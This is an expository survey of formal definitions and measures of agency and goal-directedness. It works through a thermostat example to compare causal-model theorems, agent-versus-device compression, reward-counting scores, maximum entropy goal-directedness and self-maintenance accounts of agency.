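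Adapting is stronger evidence for agency than failing to adapt is against it. If a system adapts, and stops adapting when its actions have no effect, that is good evidence that it acts as it does because of the effects. A system that doesn't adapt may still be an agent that hasn't noticed the change or doesn't care about it. For example, someone who never feels the cold has no reason to change a habit because the heater now works backward. Failing to adapt to one change therefore counts against agency only if the system knew about the change and had something at stake.

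### Adapting to every change

The heater with one extra bit adapts to a single swap and not much else. If somebody swapped the wires every night, it would change policy just as the wires changed again, and would be wrong every day after the first. A person would soon see the pattern. The adaptation requirement doesn't specify how many changes an agent has to cope with. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers the opposite extreme, a system that copes with all of them.

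In this setting, a system makes one choice, and its utility depends on that choice and on variables in its environment, some of which it may not observe. An intervention changes a variable's value, for example by fixing or flipping it, and may do so only with some probability. The system learns which intervention applies and responds with a policy. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

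Richens and Everitt prove that if regret is zero under every such intervention, the system's policies determine the full causal model of everything that affects utility, including the probabilities. The only exceptions are finely tuned cases in which certain quantities exactly cancel. If regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to regret. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for each intervention.

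The proof looks for the point at which the system switches from one choice to another. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, work through a small case. A system chooses 0 or 1 and scores a point if its choice matches a hidden variable $A$. When another variable, $B$, is 0, the chance that $A$ is 0 is 0.7, but an observer doesn't know that. The observer sets $B$ to 0 with probability $q$, and otherwise sets $A$ to 1. Choosing 0 then succeeds with probability $0.7q$, and choosing 1 succeeds with probability $0.3q+(1-q)$. These are equal at $q=\tfrac57$, so an optimal system chooses 1 below that value and 0 above it. The observer sees only where the choice switches, but can work backward from it:

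$$P(A=0 \mid B=0)=\frac{1}{2q}=\frac{7}{10}.$$

A similar experiment with $B$ set to 1 gives 0.1, so $B$ must influence $A$. Enough experiments of this kind recover the whole model.

This result is much stronger than the one by Virgo and colleagues, which lets an observer attribute some model, possibly a trivial one, to anything that regulates successfully. Here the model is accurate, and the system could not have responded correctly without the information in it. Levine cautions that the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the system represents this information internally.

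*summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that the theorem treats an agent as something that takes in an intervention and returns a policy, which leaves out the problem of finding out what has changed. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one.

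The theorem doesn't explain what a thermostat lacks, because thermostats lie outside its setting. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's choice doesn't alter the environment variables that determine utility. A diagnosis, for example, can be right or wrong without changing the disease. But a thermostat's output changes the temperature, which comfort depends on. One could make the one-step heater example fit by scoring the switch's position directly against the starting temperature and the wiring. But the theorem takes the utility function as known, so this version would assume that the system knows the switch's effects instead of showing that it must know them to be robust.

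Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for tasks in which actions do affect the environment, in the workshop paper *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. One of its examples, a sprinkler that keeps grass wet, is very like a thermostat. But the paper's algorithm takes an action's immediate effects as given, and the swap in the heater example changes those effects. The algorithm also requires the action to affect utility directly, and not only through its results. A fuel cost would satisfy that requirement, but "off" would then be the better output for any given final temperature, and the algorithm excludes tasks in which one output is always best in this sense.

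### New goals and new effects

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also let actions change the state of the world, but they study a different ability. The effects of actions stay fixed while the goals vary. A system receives a goal made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, and its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. From the system's policy alone, an observer can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

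$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P=\tfrac12$ and the system is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 51 sub-goals and at most 0.05 for goals with 201. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell at about this rate as the system learned to handle longer goals, even though it failed completely at some of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to worlds that agents can't fully observe.

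A thermostat fits this setting better because its actions change the state of the room, but the theorem still doesn't apply to it. Its dial can set a single goal, such as 22 degrees, but not a sequence of goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal concerns only the very next state, we can't infer anything definite about the transition probabilities, even from an optimal policy. For instance, we might learn that "on" is more likely than "off" to make a cold room comfortable, but not whether "on" works nine times in ten or six. The heater example also violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, since its room never cools down. And because the theorem holds the effects of actions fixed, it doesn't cover a swapped switch.

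Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If a room's temperature and the reading on its wall thermometer always change together, a system that only has to bring about certain combinations of the two can plan without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this once somebody holds a candle under the thermometer, which raises the reading without warming the room.

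Counterfactual adaptation differs in a similar way from retargetability, the property in *The ground of optimization* that Kenton and colleagues call redirectability. A system is retargeted when it is given a new target while its actions keep the same effects, and it adapts when it keeps its target but changes its policy because its actions have different effects. Anyone can retarget a thermostat by turning the dial, but the new policy then comes from that person. To adapt, the thermostat would have to change its own settings after somebody altered the heater.

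Retargetability therefore requires less of the system itself than adaptation does. A heater that a chip keeps always on will, over many steps, make the room hot from any starting temperature, and changing one bit in the chip could turn it into a thermostat. The heater is a retargetable optimizing system even though it ignores the temperature and doesn't adapt. A tree is harder to retarget, since growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells. Kenton and colleagues object that it isn't clear how retargetability could identify the agent within a larger system, because altering almost any part changes the outcome. For example, covering the heater with a blanket affects the room's final temperature just as reprogramming the chip does.

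Robustness, another measure in *The ground of optimization*, is arguably closer to adaptation. The robot that lifts a ball over a barrier does so because letting the ball roll no longer works.

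## The view that only some utility functions count

Using a causal model does not by itself keep a definition of agency from being trivially satisfied. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses models like those of Kenton and colleagues and treats agency as rational, goal-driven behavior. It points out that, under this definition, every object-level variable in such a model is an agent with a constant utility function.

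Defenders of utility accounts therefore need a rule that excludes constant and indicator utilities but keeps ordinary goals like cheese or a comfortable room. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions or preventing utility from depending on the system's own actions.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same system. A device description gives the system's outputs as a function of its inputs. An agent description gives a utility function and assumes that the system usually picks the best action. An observer then calculates which kind of description better predicts what the system did.

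Let $x$ be the inputs and $y$ the outputs. $M_d(y \mid x)$ is the probability of those outputs averaged over all the device descriptions, each with a prior weight, and $M_g(y \mid x)$ is the same average over the agent descriptions. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

Neither trivial utility function gives an agent description an advantage over a device description. A constant utility predicts no better than chance, and an indicator utility is about as long as the device description, so it gains nothing if longer descriptions have lower weights. An agent description does better only when a short goal predicts a long list of outputs.

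AlphaGo's policy network suggests moves in the game of Go by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description. Attributing a goal to a falling stone doesn't help in the same way. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly.

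Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. They allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. A device's next move could depend on its last move and on what was directly in front of it, which might be a wall, an empty square or a balloon of any of the four colors. With four possible moves in each of these 24 situations, there are $4^{24}$ device functions, or about 300 trillion. Specifying one goal takes 2 bits, and specifying one device function takes 48. Both kinds of description allowed for errors.

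The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to a path. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
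| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

A triangle running in circles meets only a few of the 24 situations, so the device description only has to account for those few. The inefficient route to the blue balloon still counts as agent behavior, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. Neither description predicts the random path well, and the formula gives a 92 percent chance that it came from a device.

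The result for the triangle that changes balloons depends on letting agents switch goals partway. If each agent must keep a single goal, the agent figure rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device description does better than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. They call their definition relative because the probability reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

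They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between the two categories, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

In the heater example, suppose an observer treats the four deterministic policies as the possible devices and the four rankings of the temperatures as the possible goals, gives them equal weights, and assumes that neither devices nor agents make errors. Once the observer has seen the room start cold and seen it start comfortable, only one policy and one ranking fit the record. $M_d$ and $M_g$ are both ¼, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is ½, and watching it longer won't change that. The other three policies give the same result, so a heater that is always off also has a probability of ½. This supports Kenton and colleagues' complaint that very short policies leave nothing to compress.

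Their other objection, about the rock that blocks a pipe, seems less convincing. "It stays where it is" is as short as "it wants to stop the water," so the rock should be a borderline case, like the thermostat. The two accounts differ more sharply over the Go network. Orseau and colleagues think it is strongly suited to an agent description, whereas Kenton and colleagues generally don't count trained policies as agents.

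If the observer considers only one goal, a comfortable room, $M_g$ is 1 for the thermostat and 0 for the others. The thermostat is then an agent with probability $1/(1+\tfrac14)$, or 0.8, and the other three are certainly devices. The observer excluded them by choosing which goals to consider. Orseau and colleagues made a similar choice in the grid, where they included reaching a balloon as a possible goal but left out avoiding walls.

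### The choice of prior

The comparison also depends on how the observer weights the devices. One natural choice is Solomonoff's prior, which covers every possible computer program and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Unfortunately, some of those programs are planners that take a utility function and work out the best action. Orseau and colleagues call such a program an interpreter. Adding an interpreter to an agent description turns it into a device description, so if the interpreter is $c$ bits long,

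$$M_d \ge 2^{-c} M_g, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) \le \frac{1}{1+2^{-c}}.$$

The evidence that a system is an agent never exceeds $c$ bits, however long anyone watches it. The length $c$ depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planner, $c$ might be a single bit, and then the probability that even a champion Go player is an agent would be at most ⅔.

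Orseau and colleagues consider replacing Solomonoff's prior with a "speed prior," which also penalizes programs that take a long time to run. Planning is slow, so the prior penalizes devices that contain a planner. But it doesn't penalize the planning in agent descriptions, and Orseau and colleagues worry that everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, lowering the weight of an $\ell$-bit utility function from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$. They don't derive this penalty, and a different one would move the boundary between agents and devices.

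*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) applies compression to a system's effects instead of its policy. An observer records some feature of the world with the regulator on and again with it off. If the shortest description of the record is much shorter with the regulator on, the observer can treat the regulator as an as-if agent whose objective is to make that record simple.

In the heater example, disconnecting the switch leaves the final temperature cold or comfortable at random, so a record of $n$ days takes about $n$ bits. The thermostat makes every day comfortable, and a few bits are enough to record this. The other three policies still produce two equally likely temperatures, so they save no bits. This test therefore separates the thermostat from the reversed policy without assuming that comfort is good. But it is a version of the removal test and has the same weakness, since a bottle cap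 passes if the water level in the open bottle would rise and fall with the weather.

### Counting the rewards that a policy suits

Every policy is optimal for some reward, but some policies are optimal for many more rewards than others. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, base a score on this difference. They compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

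$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward, then optimize})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

In the heater example, suppose we draw the utilities of cold, comfortable and hot independently from the same range, so that all six rankings are equally likely. The thermostat suits the two rankings that put comfortable first, and the reversed policy suits the two that put it last. "Always on" and "always off" suit one ranking each. A random choice among the four policies picks each with probability ¼, so the thermostat and the reversed policy score $\tfrac26 \div \tfrac14 = \tfrac43$, while the other two score $\tfrac16 \div \tfrac14 = \tfrac23$.

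This difference is modest and depends on assigning rewards to temperatures. Xu and Rivera also allow rewards for transitions. Warming a cold room and leaving a comfortable one alone can then have different values, even though the room ends up comfortable either way. Under these rewards, each of the four policies is optimal for a quarter of the reward functions and scores 1.

They then add a preference for simple rewards by giving a reward to only a few states or transitions and almost nothing to the rest. They consider a sparse reward function simpler because there is less to specify. This makes no difference in the heater example. If we reward or penalize one temperature chosen at random, and break ties at random, the four scores are still $\tfrac43$ and $\tfrac23$.

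Larger worlds have too many reward functions to count, so Xu and Rivera estimate the score. They generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to predict which way each one was generated. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that a policy came from optimizing a reward, the score is $p/(1-p)$. For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

They tested this on artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, where the system could always stay in place. The most useful clue was how often a policy did so, since optimal policies stayed in place less than random ones. Optimal policies also tended to pass through states with more exits. In worlds where the effects of actions were random, however, optimizing 10,000 random rewards gave a nearly uniform spread of policies. The most common policy appeared no more than three times, and making the rewards sparser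 didn't help.

Xu and Rivera also tested the classifiers on a game in which a taxi collects and delivers passengers. They trained policies to play it, then changed 70 or 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals, which Xu and Rivera report as evidence that the classifiers were not generalizing properly. This is a serious problem for the method, because a taxi stuck in a loop is not obviously pursuing any goal.

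They had more success with language models, where a classifier that examined a model's internal activity could often detect whether the model's training had used all the words in each text or only one. It is unclear whether that difference has much to do with goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that classifiers can identify a network's goals in this way. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

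Xu and Rivera also describe a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that handles the trivial utility functions more neatly, though it is much harder to compute. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces something. Leaving out some details about the system's model of the world, the agency of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{u}\Big[\min_{\pi'\text{ does at least as well as }\pi\text{ on }u} K(\pi') \;-\; K(u)\Big].$$

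The score is high if there is some simple goal $u$ that only complicated policies can achieve as well as $\pi$ does. A constant utility does not raise the score, because the simplest policy does equally well on it. An indicator utility does not raise it either, because it is as complicated as the policy it copies. The rock scores about zero because staying still is a very simple way to block a pipe, and the thermostat does too because its policy is about as simple as its goal. This is the only proposal here that excludes the thermostat along with the trivial cases, but it does so by counting only systems whose behavior is complicated.

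### Why simplicity does not reveal the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that simplicity helps little in inferring a system's preferences when the observer doesn't know how rational the system is. Because people make systematic mistakes, an observer who wants to learn their preferences from their behavior has to infer both a reward function and a "planner," which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases.

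Any reward at all is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless. One might hope that such combinations would be more complicated than sensible ones, but they are not. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so the planner and reward together can't be much simpler than the policy itself. And given the policy, a short program can construct any of these combinations:

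- a planner that always produces the policy, with a reward that is always zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with an indicator reward for the policy
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

All three are therefore about as simple as possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to their length. Simplicity therefore doesn't favor a thermostat that wants a comfortable room and always does the best thing over one that wants an uncomfortable room and always does the worst.

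Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any realistic account of a person is much more complicated than these trivial ones. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the exact size of each such effect and how much of it is a mistake. Cultures and individuals differ about what is rational, so these judgments add information that the behavior doesn't contain. The argument for this conjecture is informal. The argument about simplicity also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen account is very short.

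The result concerns what a system wants more than whether it is an agent. A thermostat that wants discomfort and is always wrong would still be an agent of some kind. But a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward is really a device, so the result raises the same difficulty as the interpreter. Adding such a planner turns an agent into a device while adding little complexity, and an indicator reward does the reverse just as simply, so simplicity alone can't separate agents from devices by much.

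Orseau and colleagues, like Xu and Rivera, avoid most of this by assuming in advance that the planner usually picks a good action. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, one that observation can't establish. They don't think such assumptions are hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. The assumption also has to be fairly strict. Orseau and colleagues allow any error rate from 0 to 1, and when there are only two actions, an agent with an error rate of 1 always takes the worse one.

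### Scoring a policy against a chosen target

MacDermott and colleagues restrict what the utility function may depend on. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function $U$ than by assuming it chooses at random.

To get predictions for an imperfect system, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. The MEG of a policy $\pi$ comes from whichever of these policies, $\pi'$, predicts it best. For a single decision with $k$ possible actions,

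$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi'(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac1k\right], \qquad \pi'(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,\,s]}.$$

Here $s$ is what the system observes and $a$ is its action. $\beta$ measures how reliably it pursues $U$. At $\beta=0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. If there are several decisions, their scores add up.

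For the mouse that moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, let $U$ be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Setting $\beta = \ln 2$ makes the two moves likely in the ratio 2 to ½, which is exactly 80 to 20. The score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln\tfrac12 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores about 0.69 nats, or one bit, the most possible for a choice between two moves. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give such a mouse a negative score instead, but they leave the sign out for simplicity.

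MEG gives a score of zero for any utility function whose value the system can't affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the only prediction is random choice. Constant utility functions score zero for the same reason.

Rajcic and Søgaard think such cases are still a problem, because if there is no cheese in the grid, wandering about is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They concede that MEG is zero here, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get, so all behaviors are equally directed toward the cheese. That is true, but it doesn't over-attribute agency, since a score of zero doesn't make anything an agent. The real problem is that a mouse searching hard for cheese that isn't there also scores zero.

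They also imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, and suggest that the verdict depends on what "affecting" a utility function means. If utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, both moves lead to the same utility, so the prediction is random and the formula gives a score of zero.

### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The system starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right. At each step, wind blows the system one extra square toward the cliff with probability 0.3. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They calculated one MEG score using this reward and another using the utility function over positions that best fitted the behavior, which they searched for with a neural network.

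The first experiment used policies that usually took the best action but departed from it at random at a set rate.

| Rate of random action | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall toward zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. But at a randomness rate of 0.1, a free choice of utility function raises the score about elevenfold. One possible reason is that mistakes that lose more utility are rarer under MEG's model, whereas these policies are as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour. Another utility function may assign a smaller loss to the same mistakes.

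In the second experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal was one, two, three or four squares long. The scores for the actual reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 respectively. MacDermott and colleagues explain that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, because more policies do well at it. However, the score rose slightly between three squares and four. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed between 32 and 36. Even when the goal was long, the system headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behavior looked like pursuit of those squares alone.

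When the goal was a single square, the best-fitting utility function the search found scored 34.3, less than the actual reward's 37.8. The true best fit must, by definition, score at least as high as the actual reward if the network can represent that reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may miss the best utility function, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

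### The heater example and the choice of target

When nobody knows what a system wants, MacDermott and colleagues choose target variables and take the highest MEG for any utility function of those variables. In the heater example, suppose the target is whether the room ends up comfortable. A policy that produces a comfortable room with probability $c$ then scores

$$c\ln c + (1-c)\ln(1-c) + \ln 2.$$

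The thermostat has $c=1$ and the reversed policy $c=0$, so both score 0.69. "Always on" and "always off" have $c=\tfrac12$ and score 0. The next table adds three other targets.

| Policy | Comfortable or not | Hot or not | Switch position | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always on | 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always off | 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
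| Reversed | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the target is whether the room ends up hot, all four deterministic policies get half the maximum, because the switch can make the room hot only if it starts comfortable. If the target is the position of the switch, the results are the reverse of those for comfort. If the target is the final temperature, all four get the maximum, because each is the only optimal policy for some ranking of the three temperatures. With that target, only random behavior scores less, and the test is almost as permissive as McGregor and colleagues' requirement of unique optimality.

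So the decision to ask about comfort excludes the constant policies. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG is "highly dependent" on the choice of variables. They note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is the system's own actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough, so asking how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. They advise leaving the actions out. This isn't enough in the heater example, because the final temperature is not an action, and using it as the target still excludes no deterministic policy.

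One of their theorems helps explain why. If a system can affect one variable only through another, it appears at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate variable as toward the final one. The switch affects comfort only through the temperature, so every policy scores at least as high for temperature as for comfort. Moving to a more detailed description along the same causal path therefore never lowers a score and may raise it.

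Rajcic and Søgaard make a related objection about how narrowly to define a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat, and it might want to eat now or later. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. But two observers who know the heater's policy and its effects will calculate the same MEG for a fixed target. Any disagreement would be about which target to use, which is similar to Abel and colleagues' argument that agency depends on the frame.

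MacDermott and colleagues claim an advantage over Kenton and colleagues' method, which gives different answers for the same causal model depending on which variables the modeler labels as mechanisms. MEG doesn't need those labels, and it gives a degree instead of a yes or no. But it considers only the circumstances that actually arise, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest also calculating it under interventions to separate true goals from spurious ones. For the heater, this would work only with the signed version of MEG. Swapping the effects of "on" and "off" leaves the thermostat's ordinary MEG at 0.69, because always failing scores as high as always succeeding. The signed score would change from 0.69 to −0.69, while a system that adapted to the swap would keep its 0.69.

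Some later measures avoid searching for a utility function by fixing the task in advance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a system does with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score means worse than random. A system that is bad at measuring can therefore score 1 for building a mediocre tower if it could not have built a better one. If the task is to keep the room comfortable and any of the policies is within the system's abilities, the thermostat scores 1, the constant policies 0 and the reversed policy −1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also starts with a known goal, a square in a grid, and measures the share of a system's moves that are optimal. That share fell as the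 grids grew larger and had more obstacles.

Fixing the task removes vacuity, because most policies now do badly, but it doesn't remove over-inclusion. The thermostat scores perfectly on comfort, just as the perfect mouse does on cheese, and its MEG is the same 0.69. Because MEG adds up over decisions, a thermostat that keeps a room comfortable for 55 days scores 38.1, slightly more than the best policy in CliffWorld. This is less strange given that MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. The evidence that the thermostat's behavior is directed at a comfortable room is overwhelming, but the amount of evidence doesn't indicate how much of an agent the thermostat is.

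## The view that agency depends on what is inside a system

The heater example doesn't specify what operates the switch. It could be a metal strip, a small program that predicts the effects of "on" and "off" and chooses whichever gives the better result, or a lizard that needs a comfortable room and has learned to work the switch. If all three follow the thermostat policy, each scores 0.69 nats for comfort, the highest MEG possible, because MEG depends only on the policy and its effects.

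Many people would say that only the lizard, or perhaps the lizard and the program, acts for a reason. If they are right, no test of outward behavior can be enough, however well it handles rocks and constant utilities. Kagan and colleagues point out that systems built to explore as widely as possible can perform as well as systems built to maximize reward, although the two work differently inside. People who look inside a system for evidence of agency disagree about what to look for. Some look for processes that keep the system in existence, some for states that cause behavior because of what they mean, and some for a particular way of handling information.

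### Norms that come from staying in existence

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue in *Defining Agency* (2009) that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. Abel and colleagues later argued that these conditions are frame-dependent.

An observer can draw a boundary around anything, such as the lamp, pen and paper that make up a "workplace". But if every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end. A living cell makes and repairs its own membrane, so its boundary doesn't depend on an observer.

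Being an active source is harder to define. The energy requirement of Rosenblueth and colleagues would make a gliding bird passive, since the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistics don't help much either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move almost identically on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues require only that an agent sometimes change the conditions of its interaction with the world, as the diver does by jumping.

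Norms matter because an agent can fail, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. A bacterium that swims away from food, for example, is doing something wrong by the standard of its own survival. The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues judge five cases.

| Case | Marks itself off | Active source | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
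| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts are about particular interactions. The kitten is not the agent of its own warming, but it could be an agent when it crawls toward its mother.

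On this view, a thermostat is not an agent because its metal strip, case and wires don't make or repair one another, and would last just as well apart. Keeping the room at 20 degrees also doesn't help maintain the thermostat. Its set point comes from outside, and Barandiaran and colleagues say we shouldn't treat a system that only satisfies outside norms as a model of agency.

Behavior alone doesn't determine a system's goal, because the reversed policy fits a desire for discomfort as well as the thermostat policy fits a desire for comfort. On the self-maintenance account, the lizard's norm comes from its own body. A lizard that followed the reversed policy would die, so it would be failing at comfort rather than succeeding at discomfort. The account therefore avoids vacuity because it bases the goal on what the system needs.

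Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) explain that the simplest organisms fit this account well because their movements are part of their metabolism. Building themselves and acting on their surroundings are therefore two aspects of one organization. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) adds that systems far from equilibrium have goals, while other systems have only equilibria. A ball can rest at the bottom of a bowl indefinitely, but a cell has to keep working or it falls apart.

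A candle flame is also far from equilibrium and comes close to being an agent. The formal definition requires a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down on its own. The flame's heat melts wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the wax burns and supplies the heat. The network must also change its interaction with the world in a way that helps keep it going, and the flame does this by turning solid wax into usable fuel.

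Barandiaran and colleagues can still exclude the flame, because they say elsewhere that an agent must compensate for departures from its norm. A flame that runs short of fuel gives off less heat and melts less wax, which worsens the shortage. A bacterium in a poor spot, by contrast, compensates by swimming somewhere else.

A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger is a harder case because it does compensate. Charging supplies the current that runs the computer, and the computer steers the robot to the charger. Each of these processes would stop without the others. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the robot's chip merely applies a fixed battery threshold, and that an agent's adjustments must come from the system as a whole, not from a central controller. They admit that this requirement is hard to spell out. They also leave open what to say about an animal's reflexes,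 which can work independently of the rest of the body.

The account excludes a chess program that beats every human, because winning doesn't help keep the program in existence. Its defenders accept this. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, says that only organisms have so far shown both the self-sustaining organization and the built-in goal that autonomous agency requires. Moreno (2018), in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, argues that even people who want to build minimal artificial agents need to study how living things became agents. Barandiaran and colleagues don't expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word. Still, someone who wants to use the word "agent" to warn that a system plans will find it odd that the bacterium qualifies and the chess program doesn't.

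The account does not restrict agency to living things. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that being alive is not one of its three conditions, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow the self-sustaining processes to be habits or social practices. This helps the account explain how people who die for a cause can be agents, since their norms need not come from their metabolism. But it also allows more things to count as agents. The biologist Michael Levin has argued that a traumatic memory can be an agent, because it preserves itself in the brain despite the person's efforts to suppress it.

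### States that cause behavior because of what they mean

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for agency in the causes of behavior. *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999) examines when an internal state causes a movement because of what the state means. A state can have both a meaning and an effect without the meaning explaining the effect. In an example from one of Dretske's earlier books, a soprano's high note shatters a glass, and would have done so whatever the words meant. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's description of a common worry that all mental states are like this, so that their meaning never helps to explain their effects.

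The thermostat's strip has a meaning of a sort, since its curvature indicates the temperature. The curvature also closes the circuit, but it does so because an engineer wired the device that way, and the strip would still close the circuit if a clamp, rather than the cold, bent it. The engineer chose the strip because its curvature indicates the temperature, but that doesn't explain the strip's effect on the heater in the way that a person's belief explains an action.

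Some plants change the color of their flowers during the summer, which attracts a different pollinator. They have no engineer, but Dretske thinks that natural selection plays a similar role. Selection explains why plants with this mechanism are common, not why the mechanism in a particular plant has its effect. In the same way, a club's height requirement explains why all its members are tall but not why any particular member is tall.

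Dretske thinks learning is different. A bird eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and from then on avoids butterflies that look like monarchs, including the harmless viceroy. Seeing such a butterfly puts the bird into an internal state that previously did not make it turn away. The state came to have this effect because it indicated the kind of butterfly that made the bird sick. Its meaning is therefore part of why it now affects the bird's behavior.

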